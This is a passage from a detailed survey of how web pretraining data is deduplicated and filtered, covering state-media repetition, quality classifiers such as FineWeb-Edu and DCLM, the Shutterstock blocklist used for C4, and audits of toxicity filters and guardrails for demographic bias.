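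Recording the two counts separately seems best for most builders. They still have to decide how much weight to give 500 copies, but they can tell a page that stayed online for years from one that 500 sites chose to publish, and they can change the weight without repeating the deduplication.

### Repeated state media

Governments can publish the same message in many places, so state media is a good test of how deduplication affects repeated views. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) found 118 million pages from state media in FineWeb and FineWeb2. It counted outlets ranging from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to government-controlled ones such as Russia's RT. Keeping only one copy per web address reduced the English pages, which come from FineWeb, from 79 million to 21 million, but reduced the pages in other languages, which come from FineWeb2,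 only from 39 million to 37 million. The main reason for the difference is probably that FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl snapshot, while FineWeb2 removes them across snapshots.

An English state media article therefore appears almost four times on average, but other pages are repeated about as often. Keeping one copy per address removed 73% of the English state media articles, and when FineWeb's developers tried the same rule on their whole corpus, it removed 71.5% of the tokens. Deduplicating by snapshot does favour publishers that allow crawling year after year. Li, Haider and colleagues found that the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold in the most recent English crawls, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. They attribute the fall to publishers blocking crawlers.

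Deduplication doesn't limit how much text comes from a publisher that produces many different articles. Even with duplicates removed across snapshots, state media supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in *FineWeb2* and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. In both languages, more than half of those state media pages come from outlets under government control.

MinHash compares whole pages, so it also misses most text that other sites copy only in part. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared the Chinese pages of CulturaX, an already deduplicated corpus, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found substantial shared wording in 3.1 million pages, or 1.64%. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Most of the matching pages shared only some passages with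 the articles, and only 12% came from known government or news sites. A search for repeated passages could find more of these pages, though it would also find ordinary quotations.

Some developers filter pages by topic. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes filtering Russian-language pages this way. It argues that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as the war in Ukraine and LGBT rights, so the balance of text online does not reflect what people there believe. Deduplication could not correct that, since it cannot add the pages that people were afraid to publish. Topic filtering is more openly political than deduplication, but the paper discloses the choice and explains it.

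Some evidence suggests that this kind of text affects models' answers. Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text, extra training on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web pages also shifted the answers in that direction, but less. The news came last in the model's training, which probably strengthened the effect, and the team does not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

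That experiment added new text rather than varying the number of copies. The deduplication experiments varied the number of copies but measured memorisation, prediction error or test scores. None of these studies measured how deduplication affects a model's opinions.

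## Scoring pages for quality

After language identification and deduplication, a corpus still holds many pages that engineers don't want, such as keyword lists, empty shop listings and spam. Engineers mainly score the remaining pages by writing rules about the form of a text, training a classifier to recognise pages that resemble chosen examples, or having a language model grade pages against a written standard. The people who choose the rules, examples or standard determine what "quality" means in the finished corpus.

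### Rules about form

The best-known rules come from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021. They don't depend on a page's subject. Lucy and colleagues applied them to 10.3 million pages, one from each website in their study, and counted how many failed each rule.

| A page passes if | Pages that fail |
|---|---|
| It has between 50 and 100,000 words | 20.1% |
| Repeated lines and phrases stay below set limits | 13.4% |
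| It contains at least two of eight common English words | 9.7% |
| More than 80% of its words contain a letter | 3.5% |
| Fewer than 30% of its lines end in an ellipsis | 1.1% |
| Its words average 3 to 10 characters | 0.9% |
| It has fewer than one hash sign or ellipsis per ten words | 0.1% |
| Fewer than 90% of its lines start with a bullet point | 0.04% |

The clinic's 400-word page on contraception would probably pass every rule, but a page with only the clinic's address and opening hours would be too short. The eight common words include "the", "of" and "with", which a product list or a photographer's captions can easily lack.

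Engineers have mostly arrived at such rules by reading samples of web text. Penedo and colleagues were more systematic when they built FineWeb. Their deduplication experiments had produced a better and a worse version of the same 2013 snapshot. They calculated more than 50 statistics for both and derived 16 candidate rules from values that were more common in the worse version. They then trained models on text filtered by each rule and kept three of the rules. One removes pages on which at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters, and another removes pages on which at most 12% of lines end in punctuation. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%.

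Part of the engineers' choice is how much text to give up for a higher score. C4's rule of deleting every line without end punctuation improved results on one test more than any other single C4 rule, but the FineWeb team left it out because it removed around 30% of the tokens. The team's own rules still remove most poems written in short, unpunctuated lines, because such poems have the same shape as navigation menus and not because anyone decided they were bad training data.

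### Likeness to a reference corpus

A classifier can take account of words as well as shape. Engineers give it a reference corpus as examples of good writing and, usually, random web pages as examples of bad writing. OpenAI used this method for GPT-3 in 2020. Its good examples came from Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The classifier used logistic regression, which works as follows:

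score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x measures how often a particular word or short run of words occurs on the page, each w is the weight the classifier learned for it, and b is a constant. A phrase that is common in the reference corpus and rare on the web gets a positive weight. The score estimates how likely the page is to have come from the reference corpus rather than the crawl. It does not measure whether the page is true or useful. OpenAI then sampled pages so that those with higher scores were more likely to be kept.

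The people who wrote the reference corpus therefore strongly influence the result. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined who they were. Of the 311,000 domains in a public copy of the Reddit collection, 1% supplied 75% of the documents, and the most common were large British and American news sites. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

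The team then rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description and tested it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they are all the same kind of publication, and census data describe the places they come from. Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher.

Each effect was small. With the other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values raised a school's average score by one percentage point, as did a 14-point rise in the urban share of the county's population. But these advantages tend to occur together. The team's figures predict that a school in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 12 points higher than one in an entirely rural county where 20% do, if the urban school also had four times as many students and local homes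 cost four times as much. Together, the factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so they are a poor guide to any single newspaper's score.

Subject and style also affected scores. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower than those that didn't.

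Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with other measures of quality. The filter gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. On 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students, its scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on which question the student had answered. It scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below Pulitzer-winning non-fiction and below amateur fan fiction. The sample of schools was not random, and the filter was a reconstruction of one that is now six years old. The study is still the clearest demonstration that a classifier trained to recognise "good" text can instead learn the subject and social setting of its examples.

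### Choosing different examples

Later engineers kept the method but changed the examples. In *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a test bed that uses the same training recipe for every model of a given size, so that only the data differ. They tried four sets of good examples, kept the top-scoring 10% of pages each time, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset.

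| Examples of good text | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Reddit links | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The core score averages results on 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Guessing gives about 25%, so three of the four models had learned almost none of what it tests.

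The examples of high-quality text came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training assistants, and Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where users vote for the best simple explanation. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that this bases the standard of quality mostly on question-and-answer text rather than encyclopedic or book-like prose. The filter therefore favours pages that sound like an assistant's reply.

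That change also excludes good pages. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier trained in the same way and found that many pages it scored at 0% were well written and informative. The paper attributes this to the training examples. The good examples were nearly all questions and answers, while the bad ones were ordinary web pages, which include plenty of decent news articles, so the classifier may have learned to treat the format of a news story as a sign of poor quality. GPT-3's filter, by contrast, favored news because its reference corpus was full of it.

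The 10% cut-off was another choice. Keeping 15% of pages lowered the core score to 39.8, and keeping 20% lowered it to 38.7. But on the average of all 53 tasks in the test bed, keeping 15% did as well as keeping 10% (21.5 against 21.4). Li, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't adequately measure how much scores vary between identical runs, so small gaps like these aren't a good reason to keep or discard 5% of the pages.

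### A language model as judge

Engineers can define quality more directly by describing it than by supplying examples. For Llama 3, Meta's engineers described their quality requirements to the chat version of Llama 2 and had it judge whether web pages met them. Running a large model on every page would have taken too much computation, so they trained a much smaller one to reproduce its judgments. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains this procedure but does not include the requirements. Meta also tried a classifier that predicts whether Wikipedia would cite a page. Separately, it reduced the share of subjects it considered over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment.

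FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, uses the same technique with a published prompt. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching children, adding one point for each of these standards:

1. The page has some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements.
2. It deals with matters relevant to education, though perhaps superficially or in a disorganised way.
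3. It is coherent and introduces key concepts from school curricula.
4. It resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial, with little irrelevant material, at a level no higher than grade school.
5. It is outstanding for teaching children, easy to follow, and free of complex or non-educational content.

The FineWeb team trained a small classifier on Llama 3's grades, ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, and kept pages that scored at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%. The classifier's choice of pages matched Llama 3's well (an F1 of 82%), but the team treated Llama 3's grades as correct, so this figure doesn't measure how well the choices would match a teacher's.

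The third point determines whether a page stays, and it depends on relevance to school curricula. The clinic's page is coherent, but whether it "introduces key concepts" depends on whether the judge classifies contraception as a school subject. A tenant's account of an eviction or a review of a wheelchair would be unlikely to earn the point, however well written and useful. The prompt also doesn't mention accuracy.

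FineWeb-Edu contains more on education, history and politics than FineWeb, and less on business, entertainment, travel and property. The words that appear near terms for people also differ. In a sample of FineWeb, "woman" tends to occur with words such as "police", "dating" and "love", while in FineWeb-Edu it tends to occur with "pregnancy", "cancer" and "mother".

Penedo and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how well models trained on each corpus predict other kinds of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

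| Text to predict | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv research papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia on public health | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Wikipedia on the arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |

The team had focused the prompt on material for schoolchildren, partly to stop Llama 3 from favouring technical pages like arXiv abstracts, yet the model trained on FineWeb-Edu was still much better at predicting research papers. It was worse at informal writing, and worst of all at tweets in African American Language, which is nearly absent from the corpus. It was also worse at predicting posts from 4chan and misogynist forums, which many builders would welcome. A filter that selects for schoolbook prose removes both abuse and ordinary conversation, because neither resembles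 that kind of writing.

### How the 2024 choices spread

Engineers have carried both standards into newer corpora. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines DCLM's classifier with one trained partly on pages that a language model had marked as educational. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a multilingual corpus that draws partly on FineWeb-Edu, so the prompt also shaped part of that corpus. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tests two sets of good examples, DCLM's and the highest-scoring pages of its own corpus. According to Li, Fang and colleagues, the makers of Nemotron-CC and OLMo 2, two other prominent open projects, have built on DCLM's benchmark or its methods.

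*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026), from Google, replaces the small classifier with a method that groups similar pages and has a language model grade a sample from each group. The method keeps a group if nearly all the sampled pages are good, discards it if nearly all are bad, and otherwise splits it and samples again. This requires fewer judgements from the expensive model. But the prompt is still FineWeb-Edu's, so the better sampling method still applies a definition of quality that another team wrote for teaching children. An engineer who reuses a classifier or a prompt saves months of work, but can easily forget that choosing a definition of quality is a decision.

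### Whose websites the filters keep

School newspapers cover one country and one kind of writing. Lucy and colleagues wanted to know whose text gets filtered out across the English-speaking web. Web pages rarely carry information about their authors, so the researchers used the descriptions on websites' "about" pages. They took these pages from Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 and paired each one with another page chosen at random from the same site.

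The researchers used the descriptions to group the sites into 50 topics by vocabulary. A classifier separated 2.6 million individuals from 7.7 million organisations. A language model trained on hand-labelled sentences identified the roles people claimed, as in "I am a designer and mother". Software that recognises place names linked 6.5 million sites to a country, correctly in about 91% of the cases the team checked. The team left out race and gender, which people state less often and which software is more likely to get wrong.

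The team ran ten filters on the randomly chosen pages. Four were the language identifiers discussed earlier. The other six assessed quality: Gopher's rules, four classifiers with different reference corpora, and a filter that measures how predictable a page is to a model trained on Wikipedia. For the filters that give scores, the team checked which pages landed in the top and bottom tenths. If a quality filter's scores did not vary by group, about 10% of every group would land in each tenth.

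| Reference corpus | Topic most common in top tenth | Topic most common in bottom tenth | Role most common in top tenth | Role most common in bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links (GPT-3) | News, 27% | Homes, 21% | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Reddit links | News, 32% | Real estate, 20% | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News, 28% | Blogs, 21% | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
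| Wikipedia | Research, 26% | Cleaning and repairs, 22% | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |

Each percentage is the share of that topic's or role's pages that fell in the tenth. The classifiers differ only in their examples of good pages, and the results follow those examples closely. Reddit's users link to pages about games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles about prize-winners and sopranos. Lucy and colleagues conclude that these filters may really be selecting pages by subject. Pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama" were also among the most likely to fall in the Wikipedia classifier's bottom tenth, and about 20% of them did.

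A filter's type matters as much as the examples it learns from. The Wikipedia classifier and the predictability filter both learned from Wikipedia, but their average scores for the 50 topics correlated only weakly (0.38). Gopher's rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion, often because the text was short, but only 19% from sites about law. The same rules removed 20% of pages about insurance and dental care, but these pages were over-represented in the GPT-3 filter's bottom tenth, at 16%.

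Occupational prestige, as measured by surveys, had a small but statistically significant link with scores. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on all five filters that use a reference corpus. Trade vocabulary tended to widen the gaps between occupations. It raised scores for roles a filter already favoured, but lowered or did not change scores for the least favoured.

Topic mattered more for quality scores than geography did. Gopher's rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe, but 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were about manufacturing and equipment, a subject that most filters score low. There was no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product. This is evidence against the idea that quality filters simply favour rich countries, at least among sites that already publish in English.

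Another result contradicted the team's prediction that organisations would do better than individuals because they can pay editors. Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', and 15% of individuals' pages reached the GPT-3 filter's top tenth, compared with 8% of organisations'. Much of this gap comes from the many businesses selling products, but organisations were still more likely to lose pages when the team compared sites on the same topic. Their pages were shorter and more repetitive. The only exception was the classifier based on pages that Wikipedia cites, which removed slightly more individuals' pages than organisations'.

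These results describe each filter alone, while real pipelines apply several in a row. The study also predates DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Its method would work on their classifiers, but those use very different standards of quality, so they might favor pages from different occupations.

### What filtering gains

Engineers accept these side effects because models trained on filtered text get better test results for the same amount of computation. In one of DCLM's controlled comparisons of models with 1.4 billion parameters, filtering with the best classifier raised the core score from 27.5 to 30.2. Keeping the pages with the most important incoming links instead lowered the score to 26.1.

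FineWeb-Edu's gains were larger on exam questions. A model of 1.71 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb scored 33% on MMLU, and one of the same size trained on as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best open corpus on that test, needed 300 billion to do about as well.

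Similar savings appear in larger models. Li, Fang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly of filtered web text, and it scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model scored 66% with 6.6 times as much computation. This comparison isolates the effect of filtering less well, because the models differ in other ways too, and Li, Fang and colleagues had added mathematics and code to their data. Still, a saving of that size can determine whether a university or a small company can train a useful model.

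Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gain. When the DCLM team removed text that overlapped with MMLU and trained again, the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%. The gain also extends beyond school subjects, since the core score includes tests of common sense and reading.

However, filtering too aggressively can make models worse. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2021 work by Leo Gao that found this with a GPT-3-style filter. Most of the newer evidence comes from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found pretraining resilient to junk data, so it is unclear how much filtering still helps the largest models.

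### Better at what

"Better" in these experiments means higher scores on a particular set of tests, some of which resemble the filters. Pages suited to school lessons score higher under FineWeb-Edu's prompt, and the dataset's biggest gains came on school and college exams. Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 as the best compromise between such exams and other tests, such as HellaSwag, where a model picks the likely ending of an everyday passage. They chose the tests because small models give steady, readable results on them. Nobody measured whether the filtered model was better at answering, for example, a worried teenager's question about the pill, and Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that tests closer to how people use models might be more reliable.

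Asking people which pages are good doesn't solve the problem. Li, Fang and colleagues had 16 AI students and professors judge whether 499 pages were good or bad for training. Three people judged each page, and all three agreed on only 281 pages. The guidance used a listing for a Filipino church's telephone prayer line as an example of a bad page, and a bland article on the pros and cons of travel books as an example of a good one.

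A language model asked whether each page was helpful agreed with the judges better than any other filter. It ranked a page they approved above one they rejected about 82% of the time, but the model trained on its choices scored only 28.5 on the core tasks. Several simple classifiers agreed with the judges less, at about 73%, but produced models that scored over 31. The DCLM team suspects that people choose too narrow a range of text. Engineers have been selecting pages for their value in raising benchmark scores, which differs from their value to a reader.

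Comparing kinds of writing directly is more informative. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted English web text by register, or kind of text, such as news, instructions, opinion or song lyrics. They trained models of 1.71 billion parameters for up to 100 billion tokens, first on single registers and then on mixtures, and scored them on nine common tests.

Among the models trained on a single kind of text, the one trained on opinion (reviews, opinion blogs and sermons) ranked fourth, and the one trained on news was among the worst. These results raise doubts about the GPT-3 filter, which favoured news and gave lower scores to student writing that used "I" and "you". However, the news model did improve on MMLU, and the team notes that Norwegian research contradicts its poor overall result for news.

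A model trained on the unsorted corpus beat every model trained on one main register. Models trained on mixtures of instructions and descriptions did better still. Adding opinion brought another large gain, enough to beat a model trained on FineWeb, but then adding forum discussions and transcribed speech lowered the average score.

Which text counted as good depended heavily on the test. Instructions gave some of the best results on physical common sense and some of the worst on MMLU. Informational text such as wikis led on MMLU and ARC but was middling or poor elsewhere, while stories helped with questions about social situations. Lyrics did badly throughout, but Myntti and colleagues note that none of the nine tests involves writing a song, and they warn against concluding that models don't need lyrics. Their models were small and worked only in English, so the exact ranking may not hold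 for larger ones. It is harder to dismiss the finding that the ranking depends on the test, because the same set of models ranked differently on different tests.

If the finished model will answer health questions from the public, the team should compare models trained with looser and stricter filters before fixing a threshold. The tests should include health questions phrased as people phrase them on forums. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 small models in about 80,000 GPU hours total, so a few extra comparisons would add little to the compute needed for a large training run.

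## Removing pages by word lists and toxicity scores

Quality filters leave most of the web's offensive text in place. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) tested a quality classifier that used Wikipedia as its reference corpus. The classifier removed about 15% of sentences that named people but kept more than 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. Engineers who want to keep pornography and abuse out of a corpus therefore also search each page for words on a blocklist or run a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how hateful, abusive or obscene a text is.

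### A word list made for a search box

The best-known blocklist began at Shutterstock, a stock photo company. Its users had submitted billions of keywords, and the company wanted to keep the obscene ones out of its search suggestions and recommendations. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) covers more than two dozen languages, and anyone can use it or add to it for free. The staff who compiled it asked themselves, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They noted that the answer varies between cultures and called the list subjective and their best guess.

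Google engineers reused the list for C4, a corpus introduced alongside the T5 model in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They removed any page that contained a word on the list. The paper groups offensive language with placeholder text and source code as material unlikely to help with the tasks the team had in mind.

Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, interviewed 18 dataset creators, including an anonymous member of the C4 team. This person said the team took the word list "as is" because it didn't want to define pornography or obscenity, and that editing the list would have meant "putting our own beliefs about what is and isn't bad" into the corpus. A C4 creator also called the filter a "very poor and boneheaded" way to remove some porn, but thought it probably hadn't hurt the model, because most benchmarks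 don't mention sex.

The C4 team used the list unedited, which brought the beliefs of Shutterstock's staff into the dataset. The staff had chosen words that a search box shouldn't suggest. Users can still type those words, so a wrongly listed one only means a few more keystrokes. In C4, a wrongly listed word removes every page that contains it. The C4 team itself decided that one match was enough and that a match should remove the whole page instead of the sentence.

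The team could also have chosen another list. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), a paper on how language models split up text, compares a 403-word version of Shutterstock's list with a 958-word list of words purportedly banned by Google. The longer list contains all but seven of Shutterstock's words. The paper combines the two because Shutterstock's seemed to have fewer neutral words, while the longer list had more recent activity and covered more variants of certain words. Using a public list unedited does let outsiders see exactly which words the engineers used and repeat the step.

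### What the list removed from C4

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the word list. The last row and column of this table are calculated from their counts.

| Version of C4 | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
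| Difference | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, because the removed pages were more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. Some of this probably follows from the rule itself. If each word on a page has a small chance p of being on the list, then for a page of n words:

chance of removal = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each word has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the list, a rule that removes a page after one match has a 4% chance of removing a 400-word page and a 33% chance of removing a 4,000-word page, even if the two are equally decent. The rule is therefore more likely to remove long articles, court judgments and novels.

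Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used software to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Some of the non-sexual groups contained hate speech, so not all of the other 69% were removed by mistake.

Dodge and colleagues also checked 22 patterns for words that describe people, such as "Muslim", "female" and "gay", and measured how much more often each occurred on removed pages than chance would predict. Words for sexual orientation had the strongest link with removal. The researchers then read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most pages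 in this small sample were therefore the kind the list was meant to catch, but mistakes were common.

The largest differences were between dialects. The team used a model to estimate each page's dialect and found that the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The model had learned the dialects from tweets and census data, so it may be less reliable on web pages. The list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, which probably explains part of the gap.

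African American English was scarce in C4 even before the word list was applied. It makes up 0.07% of the pages in the finished corpus, or about 260,000. If the list removed 42% of these pages, an engineer who dropped it would raise the count to roughly 440,000, which is still only 0.11% of the corpus.

The list also affected how T5 processes text. The model splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and Google's engineers built the English part of that vocabulary from the filtered corpus. Because the filter had removed every page with the word "sex", the vocabulary has no piece for it, and T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex". Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text at all.

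### Word lists after C4

Meta's engineers used word lists more narrowly. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, they first removed sites known for adult content, then used "dirty word" counting to catch adult sites they had missed. The paper cites C4's method but doesn't give the words or the number that triggers removal. If that number is higher than one, counting is an improvement, because a page that mentions sex once would be kept.

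Other engineers have kept the one-match rule. *Fietje* (2024), the paper on a small Dutch model, prints its full word list, part of which comes from code for processing C4. Dutch swearing often uses the names of diseases, so the list includes "pleuritis", also the medical term for inflammation of the lining around the lungs. It also includes "zak", an ordinary word for a bag. The paper acknowledges that the list is strict and contains ambiguous words, but explains that Fietje started from an already trained model and needed only good text. It proposes using classifiers for future versions.

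*Alignment Pretraining* offers a better list to copy, because it tested the list against a stated goal. The paper chose terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator" by hand to catch writing about AI turning against people. It then labelled 529 documents, 230 of which showed intelligent non-humans in conflict with humans, and required the list to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The list also caught plenty of text on software, ecology and government. Most of the labelled documents came from pages with science-fiction terms or from collections of writing on AI safety, so the list may do worse on other kinds of page.

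A word list can filter out other subjects just as well as obscenity. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, observes that keyword and site filters can easily remove specific facts or historical events. It adds that filtering a public dataset also influences other developers' models without their knowledge. Any developer who trains on C4 inherits the guesses in Shutterstock's word list in the same way, although C4's makers weren't censoring anyone.

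### Where toxicity classifiers get their labels

A word list treats a page on contraception and an advertisement for pornography alike if both contain "sex". A toxicity classifier combines evidence from all the words in a text and returns a score, which the engineer compares with a threshold. The classifier can catch an insult made of ordinary words and pass a harmless sentence that contains a rude one. Its accuracy depends on the examples it learned from.

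Many of those examples come from Jigsaw, a Google unit that published large sets of online comments with human raters' judgements of whether each was toxic. The classifier used for the Allen Institute for AI's Dolma corpus was trained on Jigsaw's data. Another classifier, HateBERT, was trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse, so it depends on Reddit's decisions about which communities to ban. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier studies in which hate-speech classifiers reproduced their raters' stereotypes and misread slurs that queer speakers use about themselves. The genres also differ, since a comment aimed at another user is quite unlike most web pages.

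Jigsaw also runs Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in language research and documents how much researchers came to depend on this one proprietary tool. The service's last day is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, an engineer who filtered a corpus with the service and did not save the scores will be unable to reproduce the result.

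Classifiers also differ in which sentences they flag. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that, on the same web text, Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, a free tool called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective API did, but only 35.8% of those that Dolma's classifier did.

### A survey of 55 technical reports

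That comparison was part of a wider study in which Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English language models and datasets and found eight ways of keeping harmful text out of pretraining data.

| Approach | A model whose makers used it |
|---|---|
| Using only established sources, such as Wikipedia | BERT |
| Choosing pages by a signal such as Reddit votes | GPT-3 |
| Quality classifier | GLaM |
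| Toxicity classifier | OLMo |
| Word lists and other rules | T5 |
| Lists of banned sites | Falcon |
| Human review of sources or text | BLOOM |
| The company's own safety policy | Gemini |

They found no mention of such filtering for ten more models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral. The classification is not fully reliable, because it lists Meta as detecting but not removing toxic text for Llama 3, while Meta's paper describes removing harmful and adult sites.

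The researchers then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl pages from August 2024. Each sample had about 103,000 pages, on which software found some 128,000 mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. The researchers classified these people by gender and as either Western or "post-colonial", a group that also includes minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

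| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase (slurs) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality, based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
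| Quality, based on Reddit links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

All five harm filters removed mentions of women at least as often as mentions of men from the same background, though for Perspective API the difference is tiny. Part of the gap is intended, since the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, which is not one of the group's most common occupations in the samples.

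The quality filters removed far more mentions of people in every group than the harm filters did, and more mentions of men than of women. The filter based on Reddit links removed nearly eight times as many mentions of Western women as the Shutterstock list did. The test understates how much the harm filters would remove in a pipeline like C4's, because it removed single sentences, while C4's rule removes the whole page.

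The most frequent matches raise doubts about both lists. For Shutterstock's list, the top five were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Every sentence in the test names a person, so some of the "dick" matches probably refer to men called Dick. For Hatebase, the top five included "slave" and the phrase "married to".

### The June 2026 audit

Stranisci and colleagues extended this work to people described by identity as well as by name. They compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which are models that check users' questions and a chatbot's answers for harmful content. The filters were the Shutterstock list, Hatebase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT. The guardrails were Llama Guard 3 from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba and MD-Judge from academic researchers.

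The team collected 102,727 English pages from one Common Crawl snapshot and picked out sentences that mention gender or geographical origin. Its main comparison uses 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged. Each figure below is the share of a group's sentences in this set that a given filter flagged.

| Sentences mentioning | Shutterstock | Hatebase | Dolma | HateBERT | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
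|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 0.1% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 0.1% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 0.2% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2% | 3.0% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 51.8% | 59.9% | 82.7% |
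| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 0.4% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, which the team attributes to its slurs targeting other groups. HateBERT flagged so little that its figures are almost meaningless.

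These percentages are not removal rates. In an invented example, a list of sexual terms treats two groups identically, but a second filter treats them differently.

| | Group A | Group B |
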